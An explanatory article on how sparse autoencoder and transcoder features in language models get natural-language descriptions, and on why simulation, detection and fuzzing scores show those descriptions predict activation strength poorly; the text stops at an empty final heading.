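# Predicting how strongly a feature fires: why descriptions in words fall short

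## What number does a feature take on an input, and where does its description come from?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, propose a role for each part, and then test the proposal. For large language models, the parts are often "features", of which one model may yield millions, and the proposed role is a short description such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". Each feature also has a number at every point of every input, called its activation value. The description gives a fair idea of when that number rises above zero, but it is seldom enough to work out the number itself.

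### Tokens, vectors and neurons

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or sometimes single bytes. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers called an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, this vector has 768 numbers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes how the model computes it. The model starts with a vector that depends only on the token and its position. Each layer then adds to this vector twice. An attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step (the "MLP") adds something computed from the current vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Because attention brings in the earlier text, the same word has different vectors in different passages, and anything computed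 from the vector also depends on the earlier text.

A neuron, a single unit inside a feedforward layer, is a poor choice of part to study because it can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a small model with 512 such neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because few concepts are present at once.

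Mixed neurons can lower a model's loss even without superposition, as a toy case from Bricken and colleagues shows. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and sees four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two of the contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron.

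### How a sparse autoencoder computes a value

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of another network. Its encoder turns a vector into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original vector. Many papers call the features "latents" because "feature" has several other meanings in the field.

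For one feature, the encoder holds a list of weights w, as long as the activation vector x, and a constant b. The activation value is

a = max(0, w·x + b)

where w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's vector has only two entries, x = (3, 1), and that the feature has w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −1. Then w·x = 2.4 + 0.6 = 3, and a = 3 − 1 = 2. For the vector (1, 0) the sum is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is negative, so the value is 0 and the feature is silent.

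The decoder holds a direction d for the same feature. If d = (0.8, 0.6), a value of 2 contributes (1.6, 1.2) to the reconstruction, and other active features and a constant supply the rest. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values (the L1 penalty), which keeps most of them at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs of this kind, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors.

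The penalty grows with the size of a value, so training pushes every positive value down. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) tested this by freezing the decoder and the set of active features, then searching for the values that would best reconstruct each vector. For SAEs with the penalty, these values tended to be higher than the encoder's.

Their remedy is TopK, which keeps the k largest results on each token, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty. It also makes each feature's value depend on the other features. Suppose k is 2, the feature above comes out at 2.0, and two others come out at 5.0 and 3.1. The feature above is then set to 0. If the 3.1 had been 1.9, the feature would have kept its 2.0, although its own weights and sum would be the same. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*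 (2025) had to replace TopK after training to compute features independently of one another.

They replaced it with JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) developed for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. Each feature has a threshold, and its value is w·x + b if that sum is above the threshold and zero if it is below. With a threshold of 1.5, the worked example still gives 2.0, but a vector for which the sum is 1.0 now gives 0. The threshold is meant to separate the choice of active features from the estimate of their size. Google DeepMind (2024) gave the same reason when introducing a public collection of these SAEs, saying that the original design had trouble doing both at once.

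A transcoder has the same two halves as an SAE and, in its basic form, uses the same formula for a feature's value. Dunefsky and colleagues explain that only the training target differs. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder receives a feedforward layer's input and is trained to produce that layer's output, so its features represent parts of what the layer does. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear path from input to output, which lowers the reconstruction error, and the result is called a "skip transcoder". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that cross-layer transcoders learn to predict contributions to the outputs of all later feedforward layers. Both SAEs and transcoders are in current use. For example, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma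 Scope 2*, released SAEs and skip transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### One feature over a whole corpus

Over millions of tokens, a feature's activation is almost always zero. In the largest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of fewer than 300 of the 34 million features are active on a token, so the average feature is active on fewer than one token in 100,000. That average includes the roughly 65% of features that did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The positive values form a long tail, many of them small and a few large.

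Bricken and colleagues examined one such tail, for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its value is above 5. Each value belongs to a token rather than to a word or letter. When the tokeniser splits an Arabic character into two tokens, this feature typically fires only on the second.

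The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet takes its highest values almost exclusively on references to the bridge. Its lower values also occur on references to other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions.

A value of 5 has no meaning by itself, because the scale is a convention. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that one can shrink the encoder's numbers and enlarge the decoder's to match without changing the output. In the worked example, halving w and b and doubling d lowers the activation value from 2 to 1 but leaves the contribution to the reconstruction at (1.6, 1.2). Researchers usually fix the scale by giving every decoder direction a length of 1, or by multiplying each value by the length of its direction. The value is then the length of the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Scaling the model's vectors before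 training, as Templeton and colleagues did, still changes this value.

Features within one SAE also have different ranges. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, recorded the highest value of every feature in a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small over 17.5 million tokens. The maxima differed so much that no single cut-off could define "active", since one feature might never reach a level that another almost always exceeds. They therefore divided each value by the feature's own maximum and counted 20% or more as active. This puts all features on a common scale from 0 to 1, but the scaling depends on the strongest activation each feature happened to have in that corpus.

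### From passages to a sentence

Nobody can describe millions of features by hand, so a language model writes the descriptions. The approach goes back to experiments in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version for SAEs. They first ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and stored the feature values. For each feature, they then picked 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it fired, marked the active tokens, and listed the strength of each after the passage. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote a short description from this set. They estimate that this costs $200 per million features.

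One of their examples has passages containing "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility". The resulting description was of prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. The describing model was given the feature's activation strengths, but its description includes none of them.

The choice of passages affects the description considerably. Paulo and colleagues report that if the describing model sees only the strongest examples, it tends to write a concise description that fits them but misses the weaker ones. Sampling equally from each tenth of the activation range can produce a description too broad to mean much. Random sampling covers more of the feature's behaviour, but the description sometimes fits the strongest examples less well. Some features fire so rarely that there are few passages to sample.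 In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and half of those never fired. The describing model is also likely to miss long-range patterns, since it sees only 32 tokens at a time.

A description's fluency is also weak evidence that it is right. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of BERT, an older language model, in which human annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions depending on which dataset the examples came from. They recommend treating every description as a hypothesis until someone tests it, for instance by using it to predict the feature's values on new text.

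### When a feature fires and how strongly

Such a prediction has two parts, whether the value is above zero at a given token and, if so, how large it is. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, sets these separately, giving each feature a probability of firing and an average size and spread for its value when it fires.

This example uses a feature with the description "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" and three passages that fit the description. The values are invented, and each is the feature's value at the token "Bridge".

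| Passage | Does the description fit? | Activation value (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| We drove over the Golden Gate Bridge before breakfast. | Yes | 9 |
| Painters work on the Golden Gate Bridge all year. | Yes | 5 |
| Her mug had the Golden Gate Bridge on it. | Yes | 1 |

Someone who has only the description will correctly say that the feature fires in all three, and might guess that the mug ranks last. But the description gives them no reason to rank the drivers above the painters, or to expect a top value of 9 rather than 0.9 or 90. Later work offers several reasons why the wording doesn't settle this.

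Paulo and colleagues argue that the first part of the prediction is the one that matters, and that a description should serve as a yes-or-no classifier. Because a feature is nearly always silent, they reason, a crude rule that predicts the average positive value when the description fits and zero otherwise could capture most of the variance in the feature's values. In the example, the average is 5, so the rule predicts 5 for every mention of the bridge. If μ is the average positive value and σ is the standard deviation of the positive values, a rule that is always right about when a rare feature fires accounts for about μ²/(μ² + σ²) of the variance over the whole corpus. If the three passages are typical, μ² is 25 and σ² is about 10.7, so the share is 70% and the claim holds. It also holds for any other rare feature whose positive values have a standard deviation smaller than their average.

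The same rule accounts for none of the variance on the three passages alone, because it predicts 5 each time. The rule can therefore score 0.7 or 0 on a test of descriptions, depending on how many silent passages the test's designers include.

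## How is a description tested as a prediction?

Researchers test a description by hiding a feature's values on some text and measuring how well a language model (or, rarely, a person) can predict them from the description. Some tests require a number for every token, and others only a yes or no on whether the feature fires. Researchers also choose the passages, and this choice can affect the score more than changing the description does.

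### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the test that uses numerical predictions in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Other researchers later used it for SAE features.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains a procedure that uses three models. The subject, GPT-2 XL, is the model whose neurons are being described. The explainer, GPT-4, reads the 20 passages out of 50,000 on which a neuron is most active and writes a short description. The simulator, a second copy of GPT-4, receives the description and some text without the activation values, and predicts the value at each token.

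According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the simulator's possible answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4, like any language model, assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the prediction can be an average of these numbers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, rebuilt the simulator with an open model and describes how to calculate the average by rescaling the probabilities of the eleven numbers to add up to 1, then weighting each number by its probability. If the model assigns 60% to 0, 30% to 5 and 10% to 10, the prediction is 0 + 1.5 + 1 = 2.5.

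A model that assigns 75% probability to 0 and 25% to 10 also has an average of 2.5. The first model predicts intermediate activity, while the second predicts either none or the maximum. Averaging makes a prediction of weak activity indistinguishable from doubt about whether the feature fires at all.

The last step is to compute the simulation score, which is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true values over all tokens of all test passages. Random passages often contain no activity, so Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a "top-and-random" mixture of five passages with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. Another reason for the mixture, according to Atkinson and Feucht, is that a neuron with several unrelated meanings may have no short description that covers them all.

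OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity.

### What the correlation leaves out

Write aᵢ for the true value at token i, pᵢ for the prediction, and ā and p̄ for their averages over all tokens. The score is

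r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² ]

It is 1 when the predictions and the true values lie on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

Multiplying every prediction by ten makes each pᵢ − p̄ ten times as large. The top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold, so r stays the same. Adding 100 to every prediction also leaves r unchanged, because the average rises by 100 too. In the bridge example, a reader of the description could not tell whether the top value should be 0.9, 9 or 90, and the simulation score would be the same for all three.

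Chen proves that multiplying the predictions by any positive number and adding any constant does not change the correlation score. OpenAI's calibration step, which fits the 0-to-10 ratings to a neuron's real range, therefore cannot change the score as long as the fitted line slopes upward. The scale does matter when putting the predictions back into the network. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) introduces two scaling constants for that purpose, but its correlation test does not require them.

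Ignoring the scale is defensible because a feature's scale is a convention. The differences between a feature's own values are not, but the correlation can still be high when a predictor gets them wrong. Suppose a text has ten tokens, and a feature's true values are 0 on the first eight, 2 on the ninth and 8 on the tenth. A predictor that only separates "on" from "off" gives 0 to the first eight tokens and 1 to the last two. The numerator is then 8, the two sums in the denominator are 58 and 1.6, and r = 8/√92.8 = 0.83. The table compares this predictor with others that also give 0 to the first eight tokens.

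| Prediction for the ninth and tenth tokens (true values 2 and 8) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 1.00 |
| 20 and 80 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.97 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.93 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.83 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.38 |

A score of 0.83 would put this feature among OpenAI's best-explained neurons, although the predictor has no information about strength. The predictor in the third row misses one of the two active tokens but still scores higher than the one that finds both, because the token it misses is the weak one. A high correlation therefore shows mainly that the predictions are high where the feature is strongest. It doesn't guarantee that the description covers the weak activations or gives their size.

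Adding 90 more tokens at 0 raises the on-or-off predictor's score slightly, from 0.83 to 0.86, close to a ceiling of 0.857. That ceiling is the square root of 0.735, the share of variance given by the formula μ²/(μ² + σ²) when the positive values have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.

The score also mixes two skills, telling passages apart and finding the right tokens within a passage. Chen separates them with the identity

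r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in the true values that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. r_w is the correlation between true and predicted values within passages, and r_b is the correlation between their passage averages. A predictor that gives every token the true average of its passage scores exactly η, even though it predicts none of the variation within passages.

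On 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, η averages 0.288 and GPT-4's simulator averages 0.160, so ten numbers per neuron, one for each passage, would beat GPT-4 without indicating which token is active. Chen thinks a description should get credit for identifying the right kind of passage. But this credit can make progress hard to interpret. When Chen gave the same descriptions to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers, the average rose from 0.160 to 0.197. About 0.027 of that 0.037 gain came from differences between passages. When Chen correlated the ranks of the values instead, Jev had no detectable lead (0.074 against 0.083 for GPT-4).

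### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that testing 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $3,600 if the simulator processes all of a passage's tokens at once, and $18,700 if it processes them one by one. The cheaper method needs the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its own prompt, which providers of the leading closed models do not supply. They developed two tests that cost about $600 to $700, partly for this reason and partly because they think a description should work as a yes-or-no classifier.

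In detection, a language model called the scorer receives a description and five passages in random order, and returns 1 or 0 for each passage. One practice example in the prompt uses a description of American football positions, especially the tight end. The right answer is 1 for a passage about a Patriots tight end and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The scorer doesn't have to find the token on which the feature fires.

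Fuzzing tests a description on individual tokens. Some tokens in a passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the description. With the same description, a passage with "tight end" marked is correct. A passage about offensive line coaches is incorrect if "about" and "men" are marked, even though its subject is football.

Both tests usually report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of active cases correctly predicted) and specificity (the share of inactive cases correctly predicted). Guessing gives 0.5. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues used 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 inactive ones. Weak activations therefore count as much as strong ones, which is an improvement on a set made of top and random passages. But the correct answer is "yes" for every active passage, however weak or strong the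 activation, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the description predicts strength.

Testing a description on random inactive passages can fail to reveal that it is too broad. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the tests, gave the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but random inactive passages seldom contain the word, so the mistake usually doesn't lower the score. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing harder counterexamples from passages that activate similar features.

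The difficulty of fuzzing also depends on where the wrong marks go. EleutherAI's first version put them on inactive tokens inside active passages, and its scorer was very bad at spotting them. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their descriptions, describes a different method on its *eleuther_fuzz* page, which is to mark random tokens in inactive passages. This is easier because the whole passage is usually unrelated to the description.

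Paulo and colleagues show the effect with a feature described as firing on web addresses that contain query parameters. The description scores 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer sees either marked links or marked text unrelated to links, and it can easily tell them apart. The simulator has to predict which parts of the address activate the feature, which the description doesn't specify. Another feature fires mostly on "is", and its description mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information. This description scores 0.9 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection, because it fits the marked word well but also fits many inactive passages.

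Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing and simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.44 for detection and simulation. Paulo and colleagues attribute the closer match to the sparsity of SAE features. Each feature is inactive on almost every token, so simulation mostly involves identifying the few tokens where it is active. If this explanation is right, even simulation, which requires numerical predictions, mainly measures whether the description locates the active tokens.

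### High scores and wrong predictions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) directly checked the yes-or-no part in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL with scores of at least 0.8. They read each description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

To find false positives, researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence, then measured whether the neuron fired. To find missed cases, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the description. A manual check found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and they removed the rest. Neurons fired in 64% of the cases in which the descriptions predicted they would (precision of 0.64),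 and the descriptions covered half of the cases in which neurons did fire (recall of 0.50). One neuron, described as "days of the week", fired in a sentence with "Wednesday" but failed to fire on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Among these neurons, the best-scoring 0.6%, higher simulation scores did not go with better predictions. The scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the combined measure of precision and recall. The narrow range of scores, from 0.8 to 1, would weaken any correlation, but it doesn't explain why descriptions that score this high are so often wrong.

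Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the ten test passages. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the description covers is wrong. All five top passages contain "2000", so the error can appear only if "2001" is in at least one of the five random passages. If a fraction q of the passages in the corpus contain "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or about 5q for small q. If "2001" occurs in one passage out of 1,000, the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the wrong description can still get a perfect score. Replacing the correlation with another formula would not fix this, because the problem is in how the passages are sampled.

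Their own test also has limits. It treats any value above zero as firing, so a barely active neuron counts as much as a fully active one. It also tests neurons, which tend to respond to more unrelated things than SAE features do, but the sampling argument applies to any unit that rarely fires.

### The same feature under a different draw

If a score depends so much on a handful of passages, it should change when the passages do. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this on about 250 SAE features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the corpus, the random draw of active passages, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. For each kind of change, they calculated the share of the variance in scores that comes from consistent differences between features. The share is 1 if every feature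 keeps its score across conditions, and about 0 if a feature's score under one condition doesn't help predict its score under another.

Simulation scores were stable when the descriptions were reworded and the test passages kept, with estimates of 0.86 and 0.93. They were not stable when new passages were drawn from the same corpus, where estimates of −0.02 and −0.05 amount to no lasting differences. Detection was the most stable test overall, though its estimates for new draws were only 0.18 and 0.07. Fuzzing did poorly even under rewording, at 0.24 and 0.27, which suggests that its scores depend on how a description is phrased as well as on what it means.

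Averages over many features varied much less. On Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four corpora, including one of computer code. A published average can therefore be fairly steady even when the ranking of individual features is close to random. The type of SAE accounted for less than 7% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, while the random draw accounted for 59%.

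### Scoring well without the description

Chen (2026) tested for a flaw that such comparisons cannot detect because it is present under every condition. The software that builds a test decides where to cut each passage, which tokens to mark and how many, and these decisions may reveal the answer. Chen wrote rules that use only the layout of the test items, not the description or the words of the text, and compared their scores with those of language models.

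The largest test used fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for an SAE on GPT-2 small, covering 500 random features and 1,001 runs. In an active passage, the software marks the tokens whose value is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In an inactive passage, it marks as many random tokens as there are active tokens in the average active passage, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 30% threshold, so inactive passages get more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A rule that is given the number of marks used for inactive passages, and accepts any passage with a different number, has a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

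The number given to this rule depends on the activation values, which helps it. Chen also used a second rule, which doesn't use that number and accepts every passage with fewer marks than the largest count in the run. It scored 0.905. Chen found the second rule only after looking at the data, then fixed it in advance for a test on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. The evidence from another model, Gemma 2 2B, is weaker. On 27 runs, the first rule scored 0.981 against 0.794 for the language models, but the second rule's lead was too uncertain to establish an advantage.

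The test items in the current version of the software from Paulo and colleagues reveal the answer in a different way. Chen rebuilt these items and found that every inactive passage has a mark at the same position, while only 4.3% of active passages do. Checking that position alone separates active from inactive passages with a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

Simulation has a similar problem if the passages are cut around the feature's peak. Neuronpedia's stored examples for this SAE are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the active ones the highest value is on the ninth token. A predictor that always gives 1 to the middle token and 0 to the others has an average correlation of 0.732 with the true values. Jev, which did read the descriptions, averaged 0.478 on passages of this kind. In OpenAI's sets of top and random passages, the order is a cue because the file lists the five top passages first.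 Giving 1 to every token in those five and 0 to the rest scores 0.227, above the 0.160 of GPT-4's simulator. GPT-4 did not see that order and could not have exploited it, so the comparison shows only how low its score is.

Chen's evidence on whether the fuzzing scorers used the cues is mixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was about 4 points, which is within the range of chance. Neither model seemed to follow the number of marks. Chen then rebuilt the items so that active and inactive passages had the same pattern of marks. The two layout rules dropped to 0.494 and 0.499, while Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. In an earlier control, Paulo and colleagues gave their scorer random descriptions. Its median fuzzing score was 0.51, so its usual scores did not come from the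 layout alone.

Descriptions were also informative once Chen removed the position cue from simulation. For 49 features, Chen calculated new activation values on web text and cut 64-token passages at random offsets, usually five with activity and five random ones per feature. Guessing the middle token now gave a correlation of 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 after Chen shuffled them among features. An open model with 8 billion parameters also did better with the real descriptions, scoring 0.194 against 0.019 with the shuffled ones. Most of Jev's score, about 0.285, came from finding the right tokens within passages. The descriptions clearly carry information about the feature, but not much, since at a correlation of 0.331 predictions account for about 11% of the variance in a feature's values, even after the best possible rescaling.

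The drop from 0.478 to 0.331 seems to come from the length of the passages rather than the centred peaks, at least when Jev is the scorer. In a follow-up with 43 features, Chen varied passage length and peak position separately. Short passages raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring the peak lowered it by 0.006.

Chen concludes that the level of a score on these data is poor evidence about a description, but that the results don't show published rankings of features or SAEs to be wrong. Jev's scores on the stored passages and on the new ones ranked the 49 features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test planned in advance did not show that the cue changed the order. That test may not be sensitive enough to detect a real reordering. Chen planted a position cue in real data, but it raised the scores and hardly changed the ranking, so the test's ability to detect a reordering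 is still unproven. Chen proposes that researchers treat a score as evidence about a description only if it beats the score of the best layout rule on the same items and a shuffled description's score does not.

### Scores from untrained models

A description can pass a fair test and still describe a feature of little interest. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. They generated descriptions for 100 features per SAE and scored them by fuzzing.

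For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, a trained model received random noise in place of each token's usual vector, with fresh noise each time the token appeared. Scores then fell close to chance. The test can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it could not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

The kinds of features in each model may explain this. In the random models, a feature tended to fire on one token or a few, because even a random network turns the same word into related vectors each time. A description that names the word can predict such a feature well, so its high score is deserved. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, but the fuzzing scores did not reflect the difference.

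The overlap is not universal. Scores for random versions of the smaller Pythia models were relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues used yes-or-no tests because simulation takes so much compute, so their result does not show whether testing predictions of how strongly a feature fires would separate trained models from random ones.

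## How well do descriptions predict how strongly a feature fires?

A simulation score depends on both finding the tokens where a feature fires and estimating how strongly it fires there, so a middling score could come from a failure at either. EleutherAI tested the two skills separately on Google's Gemma 2 9B, using an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 11, to see whether a language model that reads descriptions could replace the SAE's encoder. The language model would have to identify the active features, set the rest to zero, and give each active feature the right value.

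Given only the descriptions and the text, Llama 3.1, the model that made the predictions, missed more than half of the active features and wrongly marked about a tenth of the inactive ones as active. When it only had to estimate the strength of features that were certainly active, its estimates correlated only weakly with the true values, at about 0.2.

| Passages behind the descriptions, and predictor | Sensitivity | Correlation with value (active features only) | Correlation with quantile (active features only) |
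|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest passages, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Whole activation range, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Whole range plus detection score, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Whole range plus fuzzing score, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Whole range, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | not reported | not reported |
| Strongest passages, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | not reported | not reported |

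### Finding the active features

EleutherAI took 32-token passages of web text and asked Llama whether a feature with a given description was active on the last token. For each passage, EleutherAI asked this about every active feature and about 1,000 random inactive ones.

With descriptions written from the whole activation range, the 8B model's sensitivity averaged 0.42, and the middle half of passages fell between 0.28 and 0.54. Sensitivity rose with the activation value, so the misses were concentrated among weak activations. Descriptions written only from the strongest passages did worse, at 0.34.

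A predictor almost nine times as large raised sensitivity only to 0.44. Giving the small model each description's fuzzing or detection score helped much more. A score contains no information about the passage, so it presumably helps by indicating how reliable the description is. Fine-tuning improved specificity but cut sensitivity to 0.28, which EleutherAI attributes partly to the large majority of cases being inactive.

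These results are worse than earlier tests of such descriptions suggested. EleutherAI's descriptions had separated active from inactive passages with a balanced accuracy of 76%, whereas the sensitivity of 0.42 and specificity of 0.90 here give a balanced accuracy of 66%. Sampling may explain some of the gap. A detection test starts with a feature and collects passages for it, so every feature counts equally. Here, EleutherAI started with the text, so a feature that fires on one token in ten appears among the active cases a thousand times as often as one that fires on one token in 10,000.

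Features that fire often are also harder to describe. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs of the same size on the same model and found that features active on more than 10% of tokens tend to be less interpretable. These made up less than 0.06% of any SAE, but in an SAE with 131,000 features, that could be up to about 79 features. If each fired on 10% of tokens, 79 features would account for about eight of the 50 or so active on an average token.

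### Rejecting the inactive ones

A specificity of 90%, respectable in many classification tasks, produces mostly false positives here because only about 50 of 131,000 features are active on a token. A predictor with that specificity wrongly labels about 13,000 of the 130,950 inactive features as active. With a sensitivity of 0.42, it also finds 21 of the 50 active ones, so roughly one in 600 of its "active" predictions is correct.

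| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of "active" answers that are correct, at a sensitivity of 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13,095 | 0.16% |
| 99% | 1,310 | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | 131 | 14% |
| 99.99% | 13 | 62% |

The follow-up *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) feeds the predictions back into the model, where each false alarm does damage by adding its own direction to the reconstructed vector. EleutherAI therefore says specificity must be between 99.9% and 99.99%. At 99.9%, false alarms still outnumber active features by more than two to one, and the two are equal at about 99.96%.

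Larger SAEs require higher specificity. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 12 million features fired at least once in their sample, so keeping false alarms below 300 per token would take a specificity above 99.997%.

Llama was badly overconfident, so accepting only its confident predictions did not work. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it accepted about 9,000 features and found 40% of the active ones. With a threshold of 99.9%, it still accepted about 170, and an active feature was among them only 1% of the time. When EleutherAI raised the threshold until only 50 features were left, usually none of them was active.

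Common summary statistics from a test with 1,000 inactive features make the predictor look better than it would be on the full SAE. EleutherAI reports an AUC of 0.80 to 0.84, which is the probability that the predictor ranks a random active feature above a random inactive one. At 0.82, an average of 18% of inactive features rank above an active one. That is 180 inactive features in the test, but about 23,600 in the full SAE. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.24 on the test, but the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 0.003 on the full SAE.

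A wrong prediction would matter less if Llama had chosen a feature very similar to an active one. To check, EleutherAI paired the predicted features with the truly active ones so that their decoder directions matched as closely as possible. Even with this lenient comparison, it found no sign that Llama was mostly choosing features similar to the right ones.

### Estimating the strength of active features

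For the last task, EleutherAI asked only about features that were active on the final token. It calls this "cheating" because a real replacement for the encoder wouldn't have that information. Llama gave each feature a number from 0 to 9. EleutherAI compared these numbers with the activation value, rescaled to the same range, and with the value's quantile (its rank within the feature's own distribution).

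The predictions' correlation with the value was between 0.16 and 0.21, so even after the best linear rescaling, they account for at most about 4% of the variance in strength (0.21² ≈ 0.044). Their correlation with the quantile was between 0.08 and 0.11, so they account for at most about 1% of its variance.

Using the quantile removes differences in how features' values are distributed. Some features may typically fire near the top of their range and others near the bottom, and a predictor could score higher by telling these features apart, without judging the passage. This may be why the correlation with the quantile is lower, though EleutherAI doesn't test this explanation.

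The descriptions that were better at finding active features were not better at estimating their strength. Descriptions written from the passages where a feature fired most strongly had lower sensitivity than those written from the whole range of activations, but their correlation with strength was slightly higher (0.21 against 0.16). Perhaps describing a feature's clearest cases makes strong activations easier to recognise and weak ones harder. Adding the fuzzing or detection score had helped a lot with finding active features, but it barely changed the correlation.

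These strength figures all come from an 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024. EleutherAI reports no such figures for the 70B model or the fine-tuned one, so its experiment doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the descriptions and how much to the predictor.

### Why strong activations still look meaningful

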